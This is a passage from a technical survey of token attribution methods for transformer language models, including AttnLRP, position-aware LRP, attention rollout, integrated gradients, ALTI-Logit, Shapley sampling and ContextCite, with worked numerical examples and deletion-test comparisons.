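The weights come from the softmax of the matches between query and keys. For one query, write $m_j$ for its match with the key of token $j$ and $a_j$ for the resulting weight. Raising one match raises its own weight and lowers all the others, so each match affects every weight. AttnLRP approximates the softmax by its slopes at the actual matches. The slope of $a_j$ with respect to $m_j$ is $a_j(1 - a_j)$, and the slope of any other weight $a_k$ is $-a_k a_j$. Multiplying each slope by $m_j$ and by $R(a_k)/a_k$, and adding up over all weights, gives

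$$R(m_j) = m_j \Big( R(a_j) - a_j \sum_k R(a_k) \Big)$$

The bracket is positive if the value of token $j$ raises the output by more than the head's average value does. Giving such a token more attention raises the output, because the attention comes from tokens that contribute less.

A match is itself a sum of products, one for each entry of the query and the key, so AttnLRP applies the half split again:

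$$R(q_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{q_{ip} k_{jp}}{2\sqrt{d_h}\, m_{ij}}\, R(m_{ij}), \qquad R(k_{jp}) = \sum_i \frac{q_{ip} k_{jp}}{2\sqrt{d_h}\, m_{ij}}\, R(m_{ij})$$

The key's share of the relevance goes to the hidden state at the position the head attended to, and the query's share goes to the hidden state at the position it attended from. The phrase "the author of the play" can now receive relevance for its effect on the query.

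All these rules are gradient×input with constant factors, so AttnLRP, like CP-LRP, needs only a modified gradient. Within one head, the values get half of their gradient×input score. The queries and keys each get a quarter of theirs because their relevance passes through two splits, so the quarter depends on the order in which the model multiplies its factors. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses such a modified gradient to compute relevance for forecasting models.

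### The half split and the Shapley value

Achtibat and colleagues prove that splitting relevance equally between the attention weight and the value gives each factor its Shapley value if a missing factor counts as zero. If we add the weight first, the product stays at zero until we add the value, so the value gets credit for the full product. In the opposite order, the weight gets full credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each factor half. With $N$ factors, each gets $1/N$.

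This proof covers a single product, so it does not show that the map for a whole network is a set of Shapley values. It also depends on zero as the reference, which is an odd choice for an attention weight because a head's weights always add up to 1 and so cannot all be zero. Equal attention to every token would be a more natural reference. For example, in a head with two tokens, a weight of 0.75 and a value of 2 have a product of 1.5. With a reference of 0.5 for the weight and zero for the value, the product rule of DeltaTrace and MambaLIFT would give 0.25 to the weight and 1.25 to the value, instead of 0.75 to each.

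### One head in numbers

Suppose two tokens have attention scores of $\ln 3$ and 0, which give attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Their values are the single numbers 2 and 4, so the output is $0.75 \cdot 2 + 0.25 \cdot 4 = 2.5$. We are explaining this output, so its starting relevance is its own value, 2.5.

With the weights held fixed, the tokens get 1.5 and 1.0. AttnLRP gives half of each amount to the value and half to the weight, so the values get 0.75 and 0.5, and so do the weights. The relevance of the weights adds up to 1.25, and the first match receives

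$$R(m_1) = \ln 3 \cdot (0.75 - 0.75 \cdot 1.25) \approx -0.21$$

It is negative because attending to token 1 takes weight away from token 2, which has the larger value. The second match is zero, so it gets nothing. The query and the first key then each get half of −0.21.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Gradient×input | 1.09 | 1.00 | −0.41 | 1.68 |
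| AttnLRP, values only | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.25 |
| AttnLRP, complete | 0.65 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 1.04 |
| Leave-one-out | −1.50 | 0.50 | | |

Removing token 1 would send all the attention to token 2 and raise the output to 4, so leave-one-out gives token 1 a score of −1.5. AttnLRP gives token 1 a lower score than CP-LRP does, mostly because of the halving, which also affects token 2. The ratio of token 1's score to token 2's only falls from 1.5 to 1.3.

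AttnLRP's scores add up to 1.04, which is 1.46 less than the original 2.5. The difference comes mainly from the constant term of the softmax approximation. A head whose matches are all zero still attends to every token equally, which in this example would give an output of 3. The weights receive half of that, 1.5, but none of this comes from the matches. The remaining −0.04 is approximation error. Moving from equal attention to the actual weights lowers the output by 0.5, and half of that change is −0.25, while the estimate from the slopes is −0.21.

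Achtibat and colleagues count the constant term's relevance as preserved, like the share of any other bias. To someone who reads the map, it is gone. The amount can be large. With the covariance between matches and values from the analysis of gradient×input, the total that leaves a head is

$$\sum R(\text{values, keys, queries}) = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2} R(y_i) + \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2} \operatorname{Cov}_i(m, v) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}$$

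If matches and values are unrelated, half of the relevance that enters a head stays in its softmax. The whole model loses less relevance than it would through repeated halving, because the residual stream carries other relevance past the head. Still, the loss probably explains why Nishankar and colleagues found that the softmax rule retained so much less relevance than fixed weights.

### Giving the remainder to the matches

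One could force the matches to take all of the weights' relevance, as some earlier versions of LRP did. In the example, they would then share 1.25:

| Treatment of the constant term | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it in the softmax (AttnLRP) | −0.21 | 0 |
| Leave it out and rescale the rest | 1.25 | 0 |
| Spread it equally over the matches | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pass each weight's relevance straight to its match | 0.75 | 0.50 |

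Leaving the constant term out gives the first match a large positive score, even though raising that match lowers the output. Voita and colleagues spread the constant term, and Chefer and colleagues passed relevance straight through. Both treatments give relevance to the second match, which is zero. The next step of the backward pass divides by that match, so the scores explode.

Achtibat and colleagues tried both on the language model LLaMa 2-7b and got relevances as large as $10^{15}$ in magnitude, with maps that looked like random noise. The scores from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4. The model had read a passage about Mount Everest and was filling in the height that climbers reached in 1922. AttnLRP gave the highest score to the token with the right answer, while CP-LRP put a lot of relevance on the start-of-text marker and some on words like "attracts". The huge relevances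 are a good reason to reject the two older treatments. The comparison between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is weaker evidence, since it uses one example and checking for the expected answer mainly tests whether a map is plausible. As Achtibat and colleagues note, the model attends to many tokens, so a faithful map should highlight more than the answer.

### Where the softmax rule misleads

Keeping the constant term in the softmax makes the scores stable, but the rule multiplies by the match itself, while the softmax depends only on differences between matches. Matches of 0 and $-\ln 3$ would produce the same weights and output as before, but the first match would get zero relevance and the second −0.21, so the negative relevance would move to the other token's key. Adding 1 to both of the original matches, which an extra component shared by all keys could do, would reverse the ranking of the tokens,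 with 0.55 for token 1 and 0.59 for token 2. The relevance of the two matches sums to −0.21 in all three cases, so AttnLRP's estimate of the effect of attention as a whole is better defined than its division of that effect among the keys.

The slopes of the softmax also become very small when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token. Suppose the first match is $\ln 99$, so the weights are 0.99 and 0.01 and the output is 2.02. The output is now 0.98 lower than with equal attention, a drop about twice as large as before. But the first match receives a relevance of only −0.05, compared with −0.21 earlier. In the limit, a head that attends to a single token passes no relevance to its queries and keys, and half of the relevance it receives ends up in the constant term.

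Achtibat and colleagues describe this problem and point out that half of the relevance still passes through the values. For a softmax that stands alone, such as the one that produces the final probabilities, they suggest dividing its inputs by a larger constant to soften it. In their own experiments, they avoid the issue by explaining logits. Inside attention, though, the problem affects the heads we would most like to explain. A head that picks out the right author's name may well put nearly all its weight on that name, and a low score for "the author of the play" would then be poor evidence that the phrase did not matter.

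### Normalisation, gates and experts

For LayerNorm and RMSNorm, AttnLRP uses the same rule as CP-LRP, but Achtibat and colleagues derive it from a Taylor expansion at zero. They allow no constant term because a normalisation layer maps an input of zero to zero, while a softmax maps it to equal weights. This is a principled reason to treat the two operations differently, but AttnLRP, like CP-LRP, still misses effects on the denominator.

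AttnLRP also applies the half split to gated MLPs and to mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral 8x7b, which replace the single MLP in a layer with several, called experts. A small linear layer, the router, scores the experts for each token. The model keeps the top few, applies a softmax to their scores and adds up the experts' outputs with the resulting weights:

$$y = \sum_{e\, \in\, \text{top } k} s_e \, \text{MLP}_e(x), \qquad s = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\text{top } k \text{ of } W_g x\big)$$

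The output of a mixture-of-experts layer is a weighted sum, as in attention, but over experts instead of positions. Half of each term's relevance goes to the expert's output. The other half goes to the routing weight, then through the softmax rule to the router's scores, and from there to the hidden state.

Experts outside the top few get no relevance, so the scores reflect how the model weighted the experts it used, but not why it didn't select the others. If the model keeps only one expert, the softmax over the selected experts always outputs 1, and the router gets no relevance even though it determined which expert the model used.

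The rules for gates and routers complicate comparisons between AttnLRP and CP-LRP. Ali and colleagues did not cover either component, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP by holding the gates and routing weights constant. When they switched between the CP-LRP and AttnLRP rules in stages, the attention rules accounted for less than half of AttnLRP's gain on Mixtral. A better score for the full method is therefore only partial evidence for passing relevance through the attention weights.

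### Position as part of the input

Attention on its own ignores word order, so transformers add a positional encoding. Some models learn a vector for each position and add it to the token's embedding. Most recent open models, including Llama and Qwen, use a rotary encoding instead, which rotates every query and key by an angle proportional to its position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are.

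A relevance map that scores only token embeddings leaves out position. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model might predict "are" because "keys" is a plural noun, or partly because "keys" is near the start of the sentence. Bakish and colleagues therefore treat the input as pairs of a token and its position. Their method, PA-LRP, assigns relevance to the token and the position separately, and the rest of its backward pass follows AttnLRP.

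For a learned encoding, the first layer receives the sum of the token embedding $E_i$ and the position vector $P_i$, and the basic rule divides its relevance entry by entry:

$$R(E_i) = \frac{E_i}{E_i + P_i}\, R(E_i + P_i), \qquad R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{E_i + P_i}\, R(E_i + P_i)$$

If the token contributes 3 and the position contributes 1 to an entry with relevance 8, the token gets 6 and the position gets 2. Reporting only the tokens' relevance would lose the 2, which is the violation of conservation that Bakish and colleagues prove. The same split applies to fixed sine and cosine encodings, since the model adds them as vectors too.

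A rotary encoding multiplies instead of adding, and it does so in every layer. PA-LRP therefore gives each token one positional input per layer. It treats the rotation matrix as a factor of its own and applies the half split, so the matrix $M_i$ at position $i$ takes half of the relevance of the rotated query $\tilde q_i$ and key $\tilde k_i$:

$$R(M_i) = \tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde q_i) + \tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde k_i)$$

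The other half continues to the token's hidden state. Without this rule, one could hold the rotation constant and pass all the relevance to the hidden state, and none would be lost. The argument for the rotary rule therefore has to be about faithfulness rather than conservation. Bakish and colleagues argue, with a simplified example, that the older rules are unfaithful when a task depends heavily on position.

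The half split is hard to defend here because it gives the rotation the same share of relevance however much the rotation matters. At position zero, where the angle is zero, the rotation matrix leaves the query and key unchanged but still receives half of their relevance. The split again implicitly uses zero as the reference, and a rotation matrix of zeros would erase the whole query, not just its position. In a model with rotary encoding, a high positional score may therefore mean only that the token mattered to attention. This could also be why maps made from positional relevance alone did about as well as AttnLRP in Bakish and colleagues' deletion tests.

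The final map adds up the two kinds of relevance but keeps only positive shares. With $[\,\cdot\,]^+$ setting negative numbers to zero, $K$ layers, and $d$ running over the entries, the score of token $i$ is

$$S_i = \sum_d \big[R(E_{i,d})\big]^+ + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_d \big[R(P_{i,k,d})\big]^+$$

Bakish and colleagues keep only positive relevance in the final map so that negative contributions in the last layers don't hide positional relevance. PA-LRP's rules conserve relevance until this last step, but the map, like those of Chefer and colleagues, omits evidence against the output and no longer adds up to the logit. For example, a token whose entries have relevances of +5 and −5 gets a score of 5 instead of 0.

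### Rules for arbitrary computation graphs

LRP software usually needs changes for each type of model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduced DynamicLRP, which assigns rules to elementary operations such as additions, matrix products and softmaxes. Deep learning libraries record these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients. DynamicLRP follows the same graph backwards and applies AttnLRP's rules, or others, at each step. However, the graph stores only the values needed for gradients. The gradient of $a + b$ is 1 for both terms, so the library discards $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. When a value is missing, DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds a stored value from which it can recompute the missing one. It then carries out the postponed steps. With rules for 47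 operations, it covered all but 25 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including Mamba and the speech recogniser Whisper.

Coverage means only that a rule exists for an operation, not that the rule is good. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to absolute values. If $a = 3$, $b = -1$ and their sum has relevance 2, the basic rule gives 3 to $a$ and −1 to $b$, while this one gives them 1.5 and 0.5, which turns evidence against the output into evidence for it. Every head and MLP in a transformer adds its result to the residual stream, so the choice of addition rule can change a map as much as the choice between AttnLRP and CP-LRP.

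Nishankar and colleagues also work with types of operation, sorting those in an image transformer into four: linear maps, products of two computed quantities, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements of entries. An architecture built only from these types needs no newly derived rules, but the selective update in a state-space model would need a fifth rule. For some users, legal limits may matter more than technical ones. According to LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, the documentation of the AttnLRP software, LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

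### Changes to the rules in 2026

Researchers have not settled on one treatment of the attention weights. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules to models that process images as well as text. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes DAVE, a newer method for image transformers that holds the attention weights and normalisation statistics constant, as CP-LRP does. Nishankar and colleagues made the same choice.

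Achtibat and colleagues, who introduced AttnLRP, found that image transformers need the γ-rule in the linear layers outside attention to suppress noise. With this rule, CP-LRP was nearly as faithful as AttnLRP on these models, and they recommend skipping relevance propagation through the softmax when speed matters. Lee and Millan Arias also skipped this step in their test on an image transformer. In language models, Achtibat and colleagues saw no visible noise and use the ε-rule throughout.

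In ordinary LRP, a layer's weights determine how relevance is divided among its inputs but receive none themselves. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more radical change. It treats the product of an input and a weight matrix like any other product and assigns relevance to the input, the matrix and the bias, then uses the scores to guide further training. The rule still conserves total relevance, but part of it stays with the model's parameters at every layer, so the token scores alone no longer account for the output.

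## Other ways to score the tokens behind a prediction

The alternatives to LRP score tokens using attention weights, a series of altered inputs, vectors recorded during the forward pass, or the effects of deleting text.

### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

A transformer computes attention weights for every prediction, so reading them off takes one forward pass. The weight $a_{ij}$ shows how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$, and heatmaps often average these weights over heads.

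Jain and Wallace challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They studied recurrent networks that read a text and then combine their hidden states with a single attention layer. The attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. Shuffling a trained model's attention weights often barely changed its prediction. Jain and Wallace could also construct very different attention weights that gave nearly the same output, which makes it hard to call either set the explanation.

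One reason this can happen is that a head's output, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, hardly depends on the weights when the values are similar. In a recurrent network, neighbouring hidden states are computed from mostly the same text, so their values are likely to be similar.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a model computes its attention weights from the input, so weights constructed separately for each input may be ones that no trained model would produce. When they trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, the weights could not differ as much. They also gave the original weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. The network did better with these weights than with weights it learned itself, and worse with weights from the models trained to differ. On some datasets, uniform attention worked about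 as well as learned attention, so those datasets could not show whether attention explains a prediction.

These results are compatible, because attention weights can contain information about which words matter for a task even if other weights fit the prediction too. Neither paper shows that a weight measures a token's contribution to the output, and a weight alone can't, because the contribution also depends on the value. A weight of 0.75 on a value of zero adds nothing. Some newer methods therefore use attention only as an input. AT2, one of the methods that Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) compare in *Tokengeist*, learns how to combine the weights of different heads to predict the effect of deleting text. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* does something similar for regions of an image.

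### Attention rollout

In a deep transformer, the vector at the position of "cabinet" soon contains information from other words, so attention to that position is no longer attention to that word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed to follow the weights down to the input. Let $W^{(l)}$ be the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over heads. Rollout adds the identity matrix $I$ for the residual stream and multiplies the layers:

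$$A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} W^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad \tilde A = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

Each entry of $\tilde A$ is a sum over all paths from an input token to a final position, where each path contributes the product of its weights. Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural. They compared the scores with the effect of replacing each word by a marker for unknown words. For the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. A variant that treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow reached 0.70, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length. On a sentiment classifier, all three kinds of score barely correlated with the gradients (0.09 to 0.14).

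Attention rollout ignores the value vectors and the MLPs. It also ignores the output distribution, as *AtMan* (2023) points out, so it gives the same map for the output token "are" as for "is" and cannot explain why the model chose one over the other. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats rollout as describing its own propagation matrix, not how the hidden states evolve.

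Abnar and Zuidema anticipated a further problem with models that generate text from left to right. The first token can attend only to itself, so any score that reaches it stays there. If there are three tokens and each position attends equally to itself and everything before it, then after 12 layers rollout gives the first token 94% of the last position's score, the second 5% and the third 1%, even though no head prefers any token. They recommend correcting for the number of positions that each token can attend to.

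### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method needs a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance:

$$S_i^{\text{IG}} = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

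The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. It holds because the terms inside the integral sum to the rate at which $f$ changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change.

For $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ with both inputs at 1, gradient×input is zero for both. Along the straight line from a baseline of zero to the inputs, the gradient for each input is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so integrated gradients give each input 0.5. But for a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients with a zero baseline equal gradient×input, noise included. Scaling the input up or down leaves the same units active, so the gradient is constant along the line.

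Words have no obvious baseline. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) start from the embedding of an end-of-sequence marker and take 20 steps. The points in between are not embeddings of any word, so the average includes gradients at inputs that did not occur in training. A token identical to the baseline always scores zero, even if it affects the prediction. Arras and colleagues object that without a known answer there is no criterion for choosing the baseline or the number of steps.

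A baseline of zeros can also cause errors in models that use normalisation. RMSNorm removes the size of a vector, so an embedding with a root mean square of 1 produces almost its full output once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.02, and 20 evenly spaced steps would miss most of the change. Comparing the sum of the scores with $f(x) - f(x')$ reveals such errors.

Each step requires a forward and a backward pass. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the time for explaining a single 5,000-token response at over 10 hours.

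DeltaTrace, the method by Liang and colleagues that also assigns credit to gates, reaches the same kind of total without the intermediate steps. It runs the model on the real input and on the reference. In the backward pass, it replaces each activation function's slope with the secant slope, which is the change in output divided by the change in input. For a function of one variable, this equals the average gradient between the two points. DeltaTrace treats the softmax similarly, which helps with heads that put nearly all their weight on one token. In the earlier example with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the output was 0.98 lower than with equal attention, but AttnLRP gave the first match a relevance of only −0.05. If the reference has equal attention and the same values, DeltaTrace's rule gives that match the full −0.98.

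### Following tokens forwards

Instead of sending scores back from the output, one can keep track of each token's part during the forward pass. Contextual decomposition did this for LSTMs. For transformers, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, start from the fact that the last hidden state is a sum. With $U_w$ for the stored vector of the candidate token $w$, $o_t^l$ for the MLP output in layer $l$, and $T_{t,j}^l$ for what attention brings from position $j$ to the last position $t$, the logit is, biases aside,

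$$\text{logit}_w = x_t^0 U_w + \sum_l o_t^l U_w + \sum_l \sum_{j \le t} T_{t,j}^l U_w$$

Each term in the double sum belongs to a position, whose hidden state mixes information from several tokens. The method, ALTI-Logit, therefore estimates how much of each hidden state comes from each input token and splits the term among the tokens in those proportions. In an example by Ferrando and colleagues, two hidden states contribute 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, so its contribution is $5 + 1 = 6$.

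The proportions come from a measure of closeness. If a hidden state $y$ is the sum of contributions $z_j$, the share of $z_j$ is proportional to

$$\max\big(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j \rVert_1\big)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up absolute values. This is a rough measure. Suppose the contributions are $(4, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$, so that $y = (3, 1)$. The first contribution scores 2 and the second 0, which makes the first token responsible for all of $y$, although the whole second entry came from the other one. ALTI-Logit's final scores have signs, but its mixing proportions cannot.

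Like CP-LRP, ALTI-Logit treats the attention weights and the normalisation constant as fixed, but it does not trace relevance back through the MLPs. Each MLP's direct contribution to the logit at the last position is a separate term that is not assigned to any token, so the token scores add up to the logit only when the MLP terms are included. Suppose a head moves the grammatical number of "keys" to the last position, and an MLP there uses it to favour "are". "Keys" then gets credit for the head's direct contribution to "are", but not for the MLP's. This is a serious gap for subject-verb agreement, where Yao and colleagues found eight neurons that promote or suppress the correct verb.

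The method takes two forward passes and can also score individual heads. Its second pass has to follow the model's design closely. Arras and colleagues adapted the method to Llama but not to BERT, which places its normalisation layers differently and would have required a substantial redesign.

DecompX, which Modarressi and colleagues introduced in 2023, continues through the MLPs. At every position it keeps a separate vector for each input token and carries these vectors up to the prediction. At an activation function $g$ with input $z$, it multiplies each token's part of $z$ by $g(z)/z$, the same ratio that LRP uses. With the attention weights, layer-norm denominators and these ratios held constant, the network is linear in its embeddings, so splitting the logit among tokens forwards or backwards gives the same scores, apart from biases. The forward method stores a vector for every pair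 of position and token, but it can then score any candidate word without another pass.

### Removing text

Leave-one-out tests a token only in the presence of all the others, which is why it misses redundant cues. Shapley values average over other situations too. One puts the tokens in random order, adds them one by one and records how much each changes the output. With $P_i^r$ for the tokens that come before token $i$ in the $r$-th of $m$ random orders,

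$$S_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{r=1}^{m} \Big[ f\big(P_i^r \cup \{i\}\big) - f\big(P_i^r\big) \Big]$$

In each order, the changes add up to the difference between the model's output on the full input and its output on the empty one. The averages therefore add up to the same difference, however few orders one samples. Sampling more orders makes the individual scores less noisy.

Three functions from earlier sections show how the methods differ. Each cell gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$, using zero as the baseline and for missing inputs. The last column is for the small ReLU network.

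| Method | $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1) | $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3) | ReLU network at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0, 0 | 6, 6 | 2, 3 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 6, 6 | 3, 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5 | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give scores that add up to the output in all three cases, but they divide the output differently between the inputs. Integrated gradients moves both inputs together, while the Shapley calculation switches them on one at a time.

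Computing Shapley scores from 100 orderings of a 1,000-token text takes 100,000 forward passes. *AtMan* estimates that SHAP, the best-known Shapley software, and the related method LIME need several hundred thousand, which is impractical for large models. Most of these passes also use fragments such as "keys cabinet", so the scores depend heavily on how the model handles broken text. The AtMan method leaves the text intact. It suppresses attention to one token at a time and measures how much the target's probability falls, which takes one forward pass per token and needs no memory for gradients.

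ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024), scores units larger than tokens, usually sentences. It deletes random sets of sentences, records the probability of the original response after each deletion, and fits a linear regression that predicts this probability from which sentences were present. Each sentence's coefficient is its score. A penalty sets most coefficients to zero, so a few dozen runs can be enough if only a few sentences matter. If two sentences state the same fact, each gets part of the score, because some runs delete both.

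*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) applies regression to the steps of a model's written reasoning. Its method, AttriCoT, scores every step's influence on every later step, using a number of forward passes proportional to the number of steps. By default it deletes one step at a time, so the regression has just enough data to fit perfectly, and without a penalty each coefficient equals the leave-one-out score. Adding an equal number of pair deletions raised its deletion-test result only from 231.0 to 232.4 for one model on school mathematics. AttriCoT's results therefore mostly support leave-one-out on whole steps, and two redundant steps could still both score zero.

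### From one token to a long answer

Most of these methods explain one number, while a chatbot's answer can have thousands of tokens. The simplest extension is to explain the log-probability of the whole answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, which is a sum over its tokens:

$$F = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so gradient×input can score the prompt tokens for the whole answer in one backward pass. DeltaTrace also explains $F$ in a single reverse pass. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the same target, but the computation it needs grows roughly in proportion to the length of the answer.

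A model's final answer is harder to explain on its own when the model reasons in writing first, because the reasoning becomes part of the input. Relevance that reaches a reasoning token stops there, as if a user had typed it. Pan and colleagues used AttnLRP to explain answers by Qwen3-8B on a task of finding several facts in a long text. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. Of the key input tokens, 26% ranked in the top tenth when the model answered directly, but fewer than 10% did when it reasoned first. AttnLRP may still be faithful here, since a model that has already copied the facts into its reasoning may be reading them from there.

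Walker and Ewetz connect the steps with an attribution graph. They apply an ordinary method to each generated token or sentence, scoring everything before it, set negative scores to zero, and rescale the rest to add up to 1. The results are the rows of a matrix $A$, whose rows for the prompt are zero. Influence along every possible path is then

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The series ends because each token depends only on earlier ones. Suppose a prompt has two sentences. The model writes one line of reasoning, which depends 80% on the first sentence and 20% on the second. Its answer depends 80% on that line and 10% on each sentence directly. The direct scores rank the two sentences equally. Adding the graph's indirect paths through the reasoning gives the first sentence $0.1 + 0.8 \cdot 0.8 = 0.74$ and the second $0.1 + 0.8 \cdot 0.2 = 0.26$.

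The graph did better than direct scores in every deletion test that Walker and Ewetz report, with five base methods. But it has no negative scores, so it doesn't show evidence against an answer. Rescaling also gives every token the same total, whether the prompt determined it almost completely or hardly at all. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as a structured abstraction rather than a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation.

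Building such a graph token by token is slow. FlashTrace, the method by Pan and colleagues, treats a whole span as one target. The vector $v_j$ that a head reads from token $j$ is the same for every position that attends to it, so

$$\sum_{i \in \text{span}} a_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in \text{span}} a_{ij}$$

and the program needs to compute $v_j$ only once. It measures closeness as in ALTI, first for the answer and then for the reasoning, in which each token counts according to its score from the first round. For a span of 5,000 tokens this took under 20 seconds, compared with 38 minutes for the fastest alternative. On a question-answering task, its two deletion scores were 10% and 6% worse than those of a full token-by-token calculation. The scores measure how much of a token's representation enters the span, which Pan and colleagues distinguish from a direct causal effect.

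Other recent work changes the units being scored. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* sums integrated gradients over segments of reasoning to find which segments contribute to the answer. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tracks direct and indirect contributions in models that reason about images.

Tang and colleagues trace whole conversations with software agents. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. Direct attribution gives the highest score to the preceding message, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. Their method repeats the attribution for each important message and traces the claim back to the customer's health reason and an insurance entry in the booking. Across four models, it raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

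The method also uses a fixed rule that links each tool result to the request that produced it, but Tang and colleagues found in control experiments that the gain came from repeating the attribution, not from this rule. For one of the two datasets, they used open models to analyse conversations that GPT-4.1 had produced. Such a trace can show where in the text a claim came from, but it is not evidence about GPT-4.1's internal computation, which the method could not access.

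All these methods keep the written text fixed, so they do not show what the model would have written if a sentence had been missing from the prompt. Without that sentence, the model might have reasoned differently and still reached the same answer. Wei and colleagues note that finding out requires regenerating the reasoning many times, which takes much more compute.

### The methods side by side

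The pass counts below are for explaining one output number, except in the last two rows, which concern long answers. "Additive" means the scores add up to the output or to a change in it.

| Method | Passes | Internal units it can score | Signed | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | All, down to neurons | Yes | Yes, apart from biases |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | All, down to neurons | Yes | Yes, apart from biases and the softmax's constant term |
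| Gradient×input | 1 forward, 1 backward | All, down to neurons | Yes | Not in general |
| Raw attention | 1 forward | Attention heads | No | No, weights add up to 1 |
| Rollout | 1 forward | None by default | No | No, scores add up to 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward per step | Any layer treated as the input | Yes | Yes, with enough steps |
| DeltaTrace | 2 forward, 1 backward | All, down to neurons | Yes | Yes |
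| ALTI-Logit | 2 forward | Heads and whole layers | Yes | Only with the MLP terms |
| DecompX | 1 extended forward | Hidden states | Yes | Yes, if biases are included |
| Leave-one-out, AtMan | 1 forward per token | None by default | Yes | No |
| Shapley sampling | 1 forward per token and order | None by default | Yes | Yes |
| ContextCite | A few dozen forward or more | None | Yes | Only approximately |
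| Attribution graph | The base method's passes for each generated token or sentence | None | No | No, scores add up to 1 |
| FlashTrace | About 1 forward per round | Heads and whole layers | No | No |

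## Tests against known answers and against deletion

Different attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which gradient length gives the name "eastwood" the highest score of all the words and gradient×input gives it the lowest. Researchers have no list of correct scores to compare these with, so they test the scores indirectly. In a deletion test, they remove tokens in order of their scores and measure how fast the output changes. In a known-answer test, they choose inputs where they already know which token should matter and check whether it ranks high.

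Deleting tokens produces text unlike anything in the model's training, so the output may change because the text is damaged rather than because the model relied on the missing tokens. Tests against known answers assume that the model used the token in question, but it may have relied on another cue.

### Deletion curves

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with its rivals by deletion. They replaced one token's embedding after another with zeros and recorded the logit after each step, once starting with the most relevant token and once with the least relevant. If the scores are good, the logit falls quickly the first time and slowly the second. As in the tests of MambaLRP, the result is the gap between the two curves, here averaged over the $N$ points on each:

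$$\Delta A = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \Big[ f\big(x_k^{\text{least first}}\big) - f\big(x_k^{\text{most first}}\big) \Big]$$

Suppose a model gives a three-token text a logit of 4. Deleting the tokens from most to least relevant lowers the logit to 1, 0.5 and then 0, while deleting them in the opposite order lowers it to 3.8, 3 and then 0. Including the starting logit, the two curves average 1.375 and 2.7, and the score is the difference, 1.325. Subtracting one average from the other cancels some of the damage that deleting any token does.

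Achtibat and colleagues ran LLaMa 2-7b on 4,000 samples. The model either classified film reviews or predicted the next word of a Wikipedia article from the article's first 512 tokens.

| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
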